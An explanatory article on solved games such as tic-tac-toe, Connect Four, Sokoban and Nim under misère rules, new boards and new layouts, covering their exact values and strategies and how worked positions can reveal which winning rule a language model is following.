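# Solved games with changed winning rules, boards and layouts as tests of language models

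## The games, the changes made to them, and the terms used

A game is solved when a computer or a proof has established its outcome under perfect play, either from the starting position or from every position that can arise. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four are familiar examples, and a computer can find exact solutions to small levels of the one-player puzzle Sokoban. Researchers use these games to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a program can compare every move a model makes with the best move available. Many tests change the game first, for instance by making a player who completes the usual winning line lose. The changed game is less familiar than the original, but a computer can still solve it.

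Suppose a model plays O on the board below, and it is O's turn. The model was given the rule that the first player to get three in a row loses.

```
X X O
O . O
. X X
```

The model plays O in the centre, which completes the middle row and loses the game. Playing in the other free cell, bottom left, would have won, because X would then have had to fill the centre and complete a line of its own. This example is invented, but a similar confusion has been documented. In *Beyond Perception Errors*, Alam (2026) showed finished boards to fourteen vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and asked who had won or lost. Thirteen of them were less accurate under the reversed rule than under the usual one on the same boards.

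Only someone who knows perfect play under both rules can learn anything from O's completed row. If O had chosen the bottom left, X would have had to fill the centre, the only cell left. That move would also have completed a line, but it would have revealed nothing about X. On some boards every move loses under the reversed rule, so a player who completes a row there has made no mistake. On others the same move is best under both rules, so a model could find it while pursuing either goal. To tell these situations apart, a tester has to work out the result of every move under each rule. Even then, a single bad move may come from a miscalculation rather than the wrong goal.

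### The rules of the three games

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns placing X and O in the empty cells of a 3 by 3 grid, with X moving first. The first player to line up three of their own marks horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins, and a full board without such a line is a draw. If both players play perfectly, the game ends in a draw.

Connect Four uses an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. On each turn, a player drops a disc into a column that still has room, and the disc falls to the lowest free cell. The first player to get four of their own discs in a line wins. The game has about 4.53 × 10¹² possible positions, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), and the player who moves first can force a win.

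Sokoban has one player, who walks around a warehouse of walls, boxes and marked goal squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, and completes the level by getting every box onto a goal. A push can go wrong in two ways, which *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) lists as separate types of failure. A wall or a second box may block the push, so that nothing moves. Alternatively, a legal push may leave the level in deadlock, meaning that it can no longer be completed. This happens, for example, when a box is pushed into a corner that is not a goal, because it can never be moved out.

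### Game value, optimal moves and minimax

The game value of a position is the result that it yields when both sides play perfectly from there on. An optimal move is a move that preserves this value. The standard procedure for computing both is minimax, which works backwards from finished games and lets each side choose its best result at every turn. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, writes it in a compact form. Let V(p) be the value of position p for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the game is over at p, the rules fix V(p). Otherwise

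$$V(p) = \max_{m} \; -V(p \cdot m)$$

where m runs over the legal moves and p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss.

The board above is two moves from the end. Under the standard rule, if O plays in the centre, X is in a lost position, worth −1 to X and +1 to O. If O plays in the bottom left, X's only move wins, so the position is worth +1 to X and −1 to O. The centre is therefore O's only optimal move. Under the misère rule, which reverses the winning condition, the value of every finished board with a line on it changes sign.

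| O's move | Standard rule: three in a row wins | Misère rule: three in a row loses |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | +1 (O completes a row and wins) | −1 (O completes a row and loses) |
| Bottom left | −1 (X fills the centre and wins) | +1 (X has to fill the centre and loses) |
| Value of the position for O | +1 | +1 |

O wins this position with correct play under either rule, but the winning move differs. Flipping the signs in a table for the standard game therefore doesn't give the values of the misère game. Both players choose differently at every level of the game tree, so a solver has to recompute the values from the finished boards.

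Several moves can be optimal in the same position. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, all nine openings preserve the draw, so a player who picks a cell at random makes an optimal first move. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) counts a move as optimal if minimax could have chosen it, and discards positions in which every legal move qualifies. A move that preserves the game's value is optimal however slowly it wins, so a tester who wants to penalise delay needs a solver that reports how many moves remain as well as the result, as Pascal Pons's widely used Connect Four solver does.

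Sokoban has no opponent, so minimax, which alternates between two players, does not apply. The text *solving games* sets one-player games aside for that reason, calling their value trivial, always a win for the first player. That holds for the start of a solvable level but not for every position in it, since one push can create a deadlock that makes the level unsolvable. The useful exact facts about a Sokoban position are whether a solution still exists and how long the shortest one is.

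How completely a game has been solved matters for testing. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished a weak solution, which supplies a strategy that secures the game value from the starting position, from a strong solution, which supplies one for every legal position. Both must run on reasonable resources, which he took to mean a modern computer and a few minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would count as solved too. In his example of tic-tac-toe, a player with a weak solution needs only to draw every game and may miss a win when the opponent blunders.

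Test boards often show positions that arise only after a blunder. On the board above, X must have passed up a standard-rule win one turn earlier, whatever the order of the moves, so a weak solution of the standard game need not cover it. A test built from arbitrary boards needs a strong solution, or a solver fast enough to work out any position on demand. This is easy for tic-tac-toe, which has only a few thousand positions. For Connect Four, Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced an 89.6-gigabyte look-up table in 47 hours on a single processor core. A test that uses whole games against a perfect opponent can rely on what Takizawa defines as a "semi-strong" solution, an intermediate kind that covers the positions that can arise while at least one player keeps to optimal play. Such a solution covers every position the model can reach, as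 long as the opponent always settles ties between equally good moves in the same fixed way.

### Four kinds of change

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game by its possible states, the actions open to the players, the rules for moving from one state to the next, and a goal function that assigns rewards to states. The changes researchers make to games affect different parts of this description.

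A changed winning rule alters only the goal function. In misère tic-tac-toe, the board, the legal moves and the point at which the game ends stay the same, but the player who completes a line loses. The term "misère" comes from combinatorial game theory, where the last player to move wins under normal play and loses under misère play (*Move first, and become unbeatable*, 2022). Alam calls the reversed condition the inverse rule and also applies it to games without lines, such as Reversi, where the player with fewer pieces then wins. Only this kind of change reverses what a player should aim for. For example, having two marks in an open row helps a player in standard tic-tac-toe but is dangerous in the misère version.

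Changing the board size or line length changes the states, the actions and the pattern that counts, but the player still wants a line. Mathematicians write m,n,k for a game on an m by n board in which k marks in a row decide the result, so tic-tac-toe is the 3,3,3 game. Connect-N is the corresponding family for Connect Four, and its pieces still fall. The "four in a row" game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) belongs with tic-tac-toe rather than Connect Four, despite its name, because players can mark any of the 36 spaces on its 4 by 9 grid. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check that a tic-tac-toe game requiring four in a row continues after one player gets three along the top row, which would win the standard game.

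A changed layout rearranges the playing area. In Sokoban, the walls, boxes and goals move to new positions, while the rules for pushing and the aim of the puzzle stay the same. A memorised sequence of pushes fails, but the skill of planning pushes should carry over. Line games can also be played on different layouts. *TTT-Bench* (2025) moves tic-tac-toe onto a cube and onto squares, and *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) uses the twelve corners of two joined cubes, where a player wins by holding all four corners of any of 23 rectangles. These versions change the winning shape as well as the geometry, so they isolate the effect of layout less well than a rearranged Sokoban level does.

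New board sizes and new layouts both test whether a model reuses a remembered strategy where it no longer fits. But bigger boards and harder levels usually take more calculation, so a model may do worse because of the extra calculation, not because it relied on memory. The misère rule largely avoids this problem on a finished board, where nothing remains to calculate, but less so during play, where the reversed game may be harder or easier than the original.

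A disguised version changes no part of the game, only the description. Rada and Lisý built several for tic-tac-toe. In one the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and whoever first holds three that sum to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers fit into a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has that sum:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Placing the square over the earlier board gives X the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 8 and O the numbers 1, 6 and 9, leaving 4 and 5. O wins by taking 5, since 9 + 5 + 1 = 15, just as O won by taking the centre. Another version adds 5 to every number, which makes the target 30, and a third describes the game as crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps. If a model plays well on the grid and badly with the numbers, its play depends on wording. Playing well on both is weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the model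 may recognise the original game. Rada and Lisý found that models often named it in their written reasoning.

Some tests also combine disguises with the other changes. Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented tags KAP and POM, under both the standard and the reversed rule, to find out how much of the difficulty came from those two words.

### Giving a model a board and collecting its answer

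In these tests, a language model receives a prompt containing the rules, the current position and the required answer format. Topsakal, Edell and Harper (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions*, gave the same tic-tac-toe positions in three formats: a list of occupied cells by row and column, a grid of letters with "e" for an empty cell, and a picture. The format matters when interpreting results, because a model that understands the rule can still choose a bad move if it misreads a picture. Testers also have to decide how to handle illegal moves. Topsakal and colleagues warned the model, told it the reason and disqualified it after repeated offences.

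When the winning rule changes, the rest of the prompt needs care too. Topsakal and colleagues' description of tic-tac-toe ends with the advice to block the opponent's potential lines. This is sensible under the standard rule but often wrong under the misère rule, where completing a line loses. A tester who reversed the winning condition but kept the advice would give the model contradictory instructions.

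In direct answering, the model must answer at once. Alam's direct prompts allowed one of two labels and no other text. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, so it can work through replies and counter-replies. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, do this by default. Their level of effort is often adjustable, and two results for the same model may not be comparable if that level differed.

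Some studies train the model further instead of only prompting it. In supervised fine-tuning, researchers show the model example prompts with correct answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own answers, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. These games suit both methods because a program can supply correct answers and check the model's, under either standard or misère rules. Alam used both methods on small open models, training on one winning rule and testing on the other.

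## What perfect play looks like in the modified games

### Misère tic-tac-toe and the mirroring strategy

Misère tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, like the standard game. The first player can secure the draw by taking the centre and then answering each move with the diametrically opposite cell. Golomb and Hales (2002) proved in *Hypercube Tic-Tac-Toe* that this strategy never loses on any board with an odd number of cells per side, provided that only a full row, column or diagonal counts as a line.

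Call the first player X. Once X has the centre, the other eight cells of the 3 by 3 board form four opposite pairs. Whenever O takes one cell of a pair, X takes the other. X's reply is therefore always available, and every filled pair holds one X and one O. Now suppose one of X's replies completes a line.

- If the line runs through the centre, its other two cells are opposite each other. X would have to hold both, which the strategy rules out.
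- If the line misses the centre, the three cells opposite it also form a line, and O holds all of them. O took the last of these one move earlier, so O had already lost.

X therefore never loses. The proof doesn't show whether O can force a draw or how the other openings turn out. Levine (2018) answered both questions in an undergraduate thesis, *Exploring Tic-Tac-Toe Variants*, using a program that works through every possible game. With perfect play, X draws after opening in the centre and loses after any of the other eight openings. The program's game tree has 549,946 positions, counting a board again for each order of moves that leads to it. With perfect play, the second player wins from 322,848 of these positions, the first player wins from 103,160, and the rest are draws. *Move first, and become unbeatable* also lists corner and edge openings as losses.

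Reversing the standard advice can lose the misère game. The centre lies on four of the eight lines, a corner on three and an edge cell on two, so a player who wants to avoid completing lines might open on an edge, which loses to correct play. The second player can also make a mistake on the first move. If X opens in a corner, O has a winning position but gives it up by taking the opposite corner, because X can then take the centre and follow the mirroring strategy. Levine recommends that O take a cell next to that opposite corner instead.

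The proof breaks down when the board grows but the line does not. Suppose three in a row loses on a 5 by 5 board and X starts in the centre. O takes the right-hand end of the middle row, and X copies at the left-hand end. O then takes the cell just right of the centre, and X copies just left of it:

```
. . . . .
. . . . .
X X X O O
. . . . .
. . . . .
```

X has completed three in a row and lost, while O has only two. The first case of the proof assumed that a line through the centre must contain two opposite cells, but this line starts at the centre and runs outwards, so it contains no such pair. On an n by n board with n odd, such a line exists whenever k, the number of marks in a row, is at most (n + 1)/2. Copying is still safe on a 5 by 5 board if four in a row loses, because a line of four that includes the centre must extend on both sides of it. If three in a row loses, X needs a different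 strategy or a solver, but may still avoid losing with perfect play.

A board with an even number of cells has no central cell, so the second player can copy from the first move. Every cell has a partner, so the proof works for any line length. For example, the second player can always avoid losing a misère game on a 4 by 4 board.

### Strategy stealing and the values of standard m,n,k games

In a standard m,n,k game, where k in a row wins on an m by n board, perfect play never produces a win for the second player. The proof is known as strategy stealing. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a mark anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy later called for the cell with the extra mark, the first player could place another mark anywhere and continue. An extra mark never hurts its owner in these games, so the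 first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so no such strategy exists.

The argument shows that the game is either a first-player win or a draw, but it doesn't show which, or how to play. It also assumes that an extra mark does no harm, which is false under the misère rule because an extra mark may complete a losing line. The smallest example is a 2 by 2 board on which two in a row counts, diagonals included. Any two cells form a line, so the first player always completes one with their second mark, which wins the standard game but loses the misère game.

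A second player can sometimes prove a draw by pairing cells in advance. Golomb and Hales give this pairing for five in a row on a 5 by 5 board:

```
v i a a f
j b h u b
c i . g c
d u h d f
j e e g v
```

Each of the 12 lines contains both cells of one pair. For example, the top row has the two a's, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right has the two v's. When the first player takes one cell of a pair, the second player takes the other, so the first player can never fill a line. An s by s board has 2s + 2 full-length lines, and the method needs two cells for each, so s² must be at least 4s + 4, which makes 5 the smallest possible s. The ten lines on a 4 by 4 board would need 20 cells, but it has only 16, so Levine had the second player use two opening moves to block five of the lines and then paired cells for the other five.

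The pairing also makes the misère game on the 5 by 5 board a draw. If the first player takes the unpaired centre, the second player opens a new pair. The first player must eventually take the other cell of that pair, because the board has an odd number of cells. Every pair ends up split between the players, so nobody completes a line.

The table combines known values for the standard games, several of them from computer searches, with results for the misère versions proved by copying and pairing. The win on the 15 by 15 board, where the game is known as go-moku, comes from Allis's 1994 thesis, which also distinguished weak from strong solutions.

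| Marks in a row | Board | Standard rule | Misère rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 3 | Draw | Draw |
| 3 | 3 × 4 | First player wins | Second player at least draws |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | Draw | Second player at least draws |
| 4 | 5 × 5 | Draw | First player at least draws |
| 4 | 5 × 6 | First player wins | Second player at least draws |
| 5 | 5 × 5 | Draw | Draw |
| 5 | 8 × 8 | Draw | Second player at least draws |
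| 5 | 15 × 15 | First player wins | Not settled by copying |

For three in a row, one additional column is enough to turn the draw into a win. The winning line of play on the 3 by 4 board is short enough to check by hand. Number the cells like this:

```
1  2  3  4
5  6  7  8
9 10 11 12
```

X takes 6. O has to reply in the middle row, because otherwise X takes 7 and threatens to complete a line at both 5 and 8, and O can block only one.

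- After O takes 5 or 8, X takes 1 and threatens 11. O blocks there, and X takes 2, which threatens both 3 and 10.
- After O takes 7, X takes 3 and threatens 9. O blocks, and X takes 2, which threatens 10 as well as 1 and 4.

O can draw on the 3 by 3 board by answering the centre opening with a corner. The same reply loses on the larger board because the middle row has a fourth cell, so X can threaten the row from both ends. Levine found that adding a single cell beside the 3 by 3 board gives the first player a win, whether the cell extends the middle row or an outer one. A cell that touches the board only at a corner leaves the game a draw.

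A player who remembers that tic-tac-toe is a draw will be wrong about a board only one cell larger. But extra space does not always change the best opening. In tic-tac-toe on a 3 by 3 by 3 cube, the first player wins the standard game by opening in the central cell, and Golomb and Hales show that the same opening also wins the misère game. After that opening, a first player who mirrors each of the second player's moves through the centre never loses the misère game, and since no game on the cube can end in a draw, the second player loses.

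### Connect Four on other boards and under the misère rule

In Connect Four, an extra disc can hurt the player who placed it even under the standard rule, because each disc opens the cell above it to the opponent. Strategy stealing therefore doesn't apply, and on some boards the second player wins. In *John's Connect Four Playground*, Tromp lists values for boards of many sizes, most of which Tromp (2008) had already published in a games journal. In *Misère Connect Four is Solved*, Steele and Larremore (2024) derived the value of the misère game for every board size and line length. The two sets of values have little in common, as a selection of boards with a line length of four shows.

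| Columns × rows | Standard rule | Misère rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | Draw | First player wins |
| 6 × 6 | Second player wins | Second player wins |
| 6 × 7 | First player wins | Second player wins |
| 7 × 6 (usual board) | First player wins | Second player wins |
| 7 × 7 | Draw | First player wins |
| 8 × 7 | First player wins | Second player wins |
| 8 × 8 | Second player wins | Second player wins |

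The standard column has no obvious pattern. Adding a row to the usual board turns a first-player win into a draw, and adding a column to the enlarged board makes it a first-player win again. The misère column follows a simple rule. The second player wins unless the numbers of rows and columns are both odd. This rule holds for every board with at least two rows and every line length from three up to the board's width.

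In misère Connect Four on the usual board, the second player wins by always dropping a disc on top of the first player's last one. There is always room because each column holds six discs, an even number. The first player therefore occupies only odd-numbered rows and the second player only even-numbered ones, so neither can make a vertical or diagonal line. If the second player had four in a row horizontally, the first player would have had four directly beneath them one move earlier. The first player eventually runs out of other columns and has to complete a line in the bottom row, on the 37th disc at the latest. Copying also avoids a loss in misère tic-tac-toe, where the player copies the opponent's move across the board instead of above it.

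When the number of rows is odd, Steele and Larremore treat the bottom row separately. The winning player answers a disc in the bottom row by playing another there, and answers any other disc by playing on top of it. Whoever first has to play above the bottom row loses, which is the first player if the number of columns is even and the second player if it is odd.

A tester can use this strategy as a perfect opponent for whole games of misère Connect Four, but it does not give the value of every position. Finding those values requires a solver for the misère rule, and shortcuts from a standard solver may not work. The search program that Böck added to his 2025 solution of Connect Four treats a position as won if a player has two threats that the opponent cannot both block. Under the misère rule, a "threat" is a cell that its owner wants to avoid, so this shortcut would produce wrong values.

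### Solving the usual Connect Four board and measuring distance to a win

James Allen and Victor Allis independently found weak solutions of standard 7 by 6 Connect Four in October 1988, 15 days apart. Tromp later computed the value of every position with eight discs on the board, which took about 40,000 hours of computer time. From those positions, a program can search to the end of the game in seconds.

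Böck's strong solution is an 89.6-gigabyte table that stores the value of each position. Building it took 47 hours and required a computer with 128 gigabytes of main memory. His program first generated the positions that can arise after each number of discs, up to the full board of 42. It then worked backwards, sorting each set into wins, draws and losses. It stored each set as a binary decision diagram, a branching structure in which positions share the parts of their descriptions that match, instead of listing the positions one by one. Earlier researchers had estimated that a related method would take 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes.

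With perfect play on both sides, the first player in Connect Four wins on the 41st disc, one short of a full board. To win, the first player must open in the centre column. Opening in either column next to it leads to a draw, and opening in any of the four outer columns loses. Only one of the seven openings is therefore correct, whereas any opening preserves the draw in standard tic-tac-toe.

A table of wins, draws and losses doesn't say how long a win takes. Böck's additional search program looks for the fastest win, or the slowest loss, and uses the table to skip moves that would give the win away. It confirmed the 41-disc result in 9.2 seconds, compared with 128 seconds without the table. Pascal Pons's solver puts the result and the distance into a single score instead. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, set out how it works. For a board of width W and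 height H with m discs already on it, a move that wins at once scores

$$\frac{WH + 1 - m}{2}$$

rounded down to a whole number. Any other move scores minus the value of the position it leads to, and the value of a position is the highest score among its moves. On the usual board, this makes the score of a winning position 22 minus the number of discs the winner will have played by the end. A player who wins with a fourth disc scores 18, and one who wins with a 21st and last disc scores 1. Scores are negative for forced losses and 0 for draws.

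The empty board thus has a score of 1, although the win takes 41 discs. *Rules of the Game*, on the website for Pons's Connect 4 Solver, describes the score as the number of moves before the end of the game, which is correct only if the end means a full board. A tester who reads it as the number of moves until the win will rank the positions backwards.

Distance also affects how a perfect opponent behaves. The Connect Four solver used in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* evaluates any position in less than a second and can delay a forced loss as long as possible. The study's solver for Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, reports only who wins, so it plays arbitrarily once every move loses. Such an opponent is still perfect in that it never gives up a draw or a win, but it may lose quickly from a lost position.

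Strong solutions become impractical on boards only slightly larger than the usual one. Adding one row raises the number of possible positions from about 4.5 trillion to 162 trillion, and Böck's program took almost two days just to count them. Weak solutions are feasible on larger boards because they can ignore most positions. Tromp solved the 8 by 8 board in late 2015. His earlier solution of the board with nine columns and six rows took some 2,000 hours and examined about 20 trillion positions.

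### Misère Nim

In Nim, the misère strategy closely follows the standard one. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several piles. Whoever takes the last object wins under normal play and loses under misère play.

Normal Nim has an exact strategy based on the nim-sum, which is found by writing the pile sizes in binary and adding them column by column without carrying. A column adds to 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and to 1 if it contains an odd number. A player who leaves a nim-sum of 0 after every move wins, because the opponent must make it non-zero and the player can then return it to 0.

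In misère Nim, the winning player makes the same moves as in normal Nim until one of them would leave only piles of one. The player then leaves an odd number of these piles instead of an even number. Each remaining turn removes one pile, so the opponent takes the last object. The winning player always gets the chance to make this switch. A position with exactly one pile larger than one never has a nim-sum of 0, so a player who keeps leaving a nim-sum of 0 never leaves that position. The opponent eventually must, and the player can then remove the large pile or cut it to one, whichever leaves an odd number of piles.

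With piles {1, 1, 2}, the winning move under normal play is to remove the pile of two, leaving {1, 1}. The opponent then takes one pile and the player takes the last. Under misère play, the winning move is to reduce the pile of two to one, leaving {1, 1, 1}, so that the opponent takes the first and last of the three piles. Each of these moves loses under the other rule, and the only other option, taking one of the single objects, loses under both. From {2, 3, 4}, reducing the pile of four to one is the only winning move under either rule, because piles of more than one object remain afterwards.

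*Advances in Losing* describes a "remarkable paucity" of games that the standard theory of misère play resolves completely, apart from those that play like Nim. In Kayles, players knock down one skittle or two adjacent ones from a row. An amateur, William Sibert, was the first to solve its misère version. Steele and Larremore cite a proof that knowing who wins the normal form of a game gives no information in general about who wins the misère form. Either form may be harder to solve. Checkers has been weakly solved but misère checkers has not, while for chess it is the other way round.

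### Solving Sokoban

Joseph Culberson proved in the late 1990s that deciding whether a Sokoban level can be solved is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. No known method is fast on every level. In some families of levels, the length of the shortest solution grows exponentially with the size of the level.

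Small levels are easy to solve exactly. In the level below, P is the player, B a box, G a goal, # a wall and a dot an empty floor square.

```
######
#....#
#.BP.#
#..G.#
######
```

The box can be on any of 12 squares and the player on any of the other 11, so the level has at most 132 positions. Breadth-first search examines every position the player can reach in one move, then in two, and so on, skipping positions it has already examined. The first solution it finds has the fewest moves. If it runs out of new positions without finding a solution, the level is unsolvable.

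Here the shortest solution has six moves: up, left, down, left, down, right. The third move pushes the box down and the sixth pushes it right, onto the goal. The player can also push the box right first and then down, but this takes eight moves because the player has to walk further. Both solutions use two pushes, so the longer one is also optimal if a tester counts pushes instead of moves.

A* search also finds a shortest solution, but usually examines fewer positions. For each position, it adds the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it always continues from the position with the lowest total. The estimate must never be too high, or the search may stop at a solution that is not the shortest. A common estimate in Sokoban is the sum of each box's distance to its nearest goal, counted in rows and columns. It cannot exceed the number of pushes still needed, because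 each push moves one box by one square. In the example the estimate is 2, which equals the number of pushes needed.

The player in the example could also move left immediately, which pushes the box against the left-hand wall. This push is legal but makes the level unsolvable. The player would have to stand inside the wall to push the box away from it, so the box can only slide up and down a column that has no goal. A box can therefore cause deadlock without being in a corner. Eight of the 12 floor squares in this level, the whole top row and both outer columns, trap the box in the same way. A solver can find such squares before it starts by working backwards from the goals to see where a box could have come from. It can then discard any position with a box on a square that this search didn't reach.

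Other deadlocks depend on several boxes. Two boxes side by side against a wall block each other permanently. If either is off a goal, the level is lost, even though each box might have been harmless alone. Solvers can detect many such patterns, but no quick check finds them all. A solver has to find a solution from a position to be certain that it is not deadlocked, and may have to search every continuation to be certain that it is.

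The number of boxes largely determines whether exact search is practical. With 25 floor squares and two boxes, there are 6,900 ways to place the boxes and the player. Four boxes raise this to 265,650, which an ordinary computer can search almost instantly. With 100 squares and ten boxes, the figure is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, more than 300 times the number of positions in Connect Four. A good estimate and early deadlock detection let a solver skip most of these positions, so it can solve some large levels, but success on any given level isn't guaranteed. A program can check a proposed solution of any level by replaying the moves, but this doesn't show whether a shorter one exists.

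## How a move can show which goal a model is pursuing

A solver can compute the value of every move in a position under two different winning rules. If the best moves differ under the two rules, the model's choice is evidence of which rule it is following. Here, a model counts as pursuing a goal if it plays as someone with that goal would, whatever happens inside the model.

### Two positions worked in full

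In the position below, it is O's turn.

```
O O .
X X O
. X X
```

Only two cells are free. If O plays top right, it completes the top row, which wins under the standard rule and loses under the misère rule. If O plays bottom left, X has to play top right, and neither move completes a line, so the game is a draw under both rules.

| O's move | Standard rule | Misère rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | +1 | −1 |
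| Bottom left | 0 | 0 |

The only optimal move is top right under the standard rule and bottom left under the misère rule. If a model is told that three in a row loses and still plays top right, it loses the game with a move that would have won ordinary tic-tac-toe.

Playing bottom left is weaker evidence of the opposite, because the move also blocks X, who already has two marks in the bottom row. A model playing ordinary tic-tac-toe could overlook its own winning cell, notice X's threat and block it, and a tester would count the move as correct. The next position, with X to move, avoids this problem.

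```
X X .
O O .
X . O
```

- Top right completes X's row, which wins under the standard rule and loses under the misère rule.
- Middle right blocks O's row. Under the standard rule, O blocks in turn at top right and the game is a draw. Under the misère rule, O plays bottom middle, so X has to complete the top row and loses.
- Bottom middle leaves O free to complete the middle row. Under the standard rule, O does so and wins. Under the misère rule, O plays top right instead, X fills the last cell, and the game is a draw.

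| X's move | Standard rule | Misère rule |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | +1 | −1 |
| Middle right | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom middle | −1 | 0 |

The correct misère move is now the worst move in the standard game, so a model trying to complete or block lines has no reason to choose it. Of the two wrong moves, top right is the best move in the standard game, and middle right is not the best in either game.

### From single positions to a test

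To build a full test, a program computes which moves are optimal under the standard rule and which are optimal under the stated rule for each position. A position is diagnostic if the two sets have no move in common. Both boards above qualify, but the empty board does not, because opening in the centre is optimal under both rules. *Move first, and become unbeatable* recommends the centre opening for both games.

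This definition also excludes positions where every move is equally good under one of the rules, including those where every move loses. In these positions, any move that is best under the other rule is in both sets.

The tester shows the model each diagnostic position with the misère rule and sorts its answers into four classes:

- correct: the move is optimal under the misère rule;
- standard-rule error: the move is optimal under the standard rule only;
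- other error: the move is legal but not optimal under either rule;
- illegal: the model names an occupied cell or gives no readable move.

The rates are hard to interpret without comparing them with random play. In a position with n legal moves, a random player makes a standard-rule error with probability s/n, where s is the number of moves that are optimal under the standard rule. The same calculation gives the rates of correct moves and other errors, and the tester averages each rate over all the positions. Random play produces a standard-rule error half the time on the first board above and a third of the time on the second. A standard-rule error rate of 45% would therefore be below chance on boards like the first and above chance on boards like the second.

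A model that is guessing may not choose evenly among the free cells. On both boards, top right is the first free cell in reading order, so a model that always chose the first free cell would seem to be pursuing the standard goal. The tester can correct for this by rotating and reflecting the boards. Each board has eight orientations, and in half of the first board's orientations the safe cell comes first.

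The pairing of the two rules on the same boards comes from Alam, who used only finished boards. The comparison with minimax and the separate reporting of illegal moves follow Rada and Lisý. This explanation adds the two boards, the test for whether a position is diagnostic, and the division of wrong moves into standard-rule errors and other errors, none of which either study used.

### An invented result

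Suppose a test has 200 diagnostic positions, 80 with two free cells like the first board and 120 with three like the second. Random play would make a standard-rule error on 40 of the 80 and 40 of the 120, or 40% overall. It would be correct on another 40% and make other errors on the remaining 20%. The table shows hypothetical answers from a model given the misère rule.

| Answer | Number | Rate | 95% interval | Random play |
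|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 35% | 28.7–41.8% | 40% |
| Standard-rule error | 110 | 55% | 48.1–61.7% | 40% |
| Other error | 16 | 8% | 5.0–12.6% | 20% |
| Illegal | 4 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% | 0% |

These are Wilson intervals, which Rada and Lisý also use. For an observed rate p in n answers, the interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

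with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it gives sensible results for rates near 0 or 1. For no successes in ten attempts, it runs from 0 to 28%, while the simple formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval assumes that the answers are independent. If many of the 200 boards are rotations of one another and the model treats them alike, the true uncertainty is larger.

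This model was not guessing, because it made standard-rule errors clearly more often than chance and other errors clearly less often. A tester who looked only at the correct answers would conclude that it was guessing, because 40% lies inside their interval.

A simple correction for chance assumes that the model pursues the standard goal on a share q of the positions and guesses on the rest. If r is the observed rate of standard-rule errors and c the rate expected from guessing, then r = q + (1 − q)c, so

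$$q = \frac{r - c}{1 - c} = \frac{0.55 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.25$$

But a player like this would make other errors on 15% of the positions, and the invented model made them on only 8%. The estimate changes if the model also follows the misère rule correctly on some boards. Guessing produces other errors 20% of the time, so a rate of 8% implies guessing on 40% of the positions. Those guesses account for 16 percentage points each of the standard-rule errors and the correct answers. That leaves 39% of positions on which the model pursued the standard goal and 19% on which it pursued the misère goal. This estimate is imprecise, because the interval for other errors allows a guessing share from about 25% to 63%. It also assumes that other errors come only from guessing, but a model might choose middle right on the second board to block.

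The tester should also show the model the same boards with the standard rule. Suppose the model finds the best standard move on 180 of the 200. If it had ignored the stated rule entirely, we would expect it to have made about 180 standard-rule errors under the misère rule. It made 110, so the reversal did change its play, but not on enough of the boards.

### Other explanations for the familiar move

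This result would show that the model can find the standard move and that, after the rule is reversed, it still chooses that move more often than chance. To conclude that the model was pursuing the familiar goal despite the instruction, the tester also has to know that the model read the board correctly, understood the rule, and could have worked out the better move under the reversed rule. Even then, the model might have had a reason to depart from the rule.

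**Misreading the board.** A model may complete a losing row because it does not see the row. *GIFT* (2026), which trains language models on games, reports that the models do not always recognise the winning condition in tic-tac-toe, especially over several turns, so the researchers added a prompt with examples of horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. A tester can check for misreading by asking about the board without mentioning winning or losing. When Alam asked which player had formed the line, accuracy was almost the same under both rules. In a test of moves, the tester can ask which free cell, if any, would give X three in a row. Misreading should also cause mistakes on the same boards under the standard rule, and there is no obvious reason why it would favour the standard winning cell.

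**Not taking in the rule.** *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on familiar tasks under changed conditions and checked separately whether the models had understood the change. Each check repeated the description of the change and asked a much simpler question whose answer differed between the usual and changed versions. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal. The check asked where those pieces started.

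The simplest way to check whether a model has understood the rule in misère tic-tac-toe is to ask it to restate the rule, but the model can pass by copying the prompt. Asking who has lost on a finished board requires the model to apply the rule. A failure on that question is harder to interpret, because most of Alam's models did worse on such boards under the reversed rule. A model that restates the rule correctly but names the wrong loser has taken in the wording without applying the rule.

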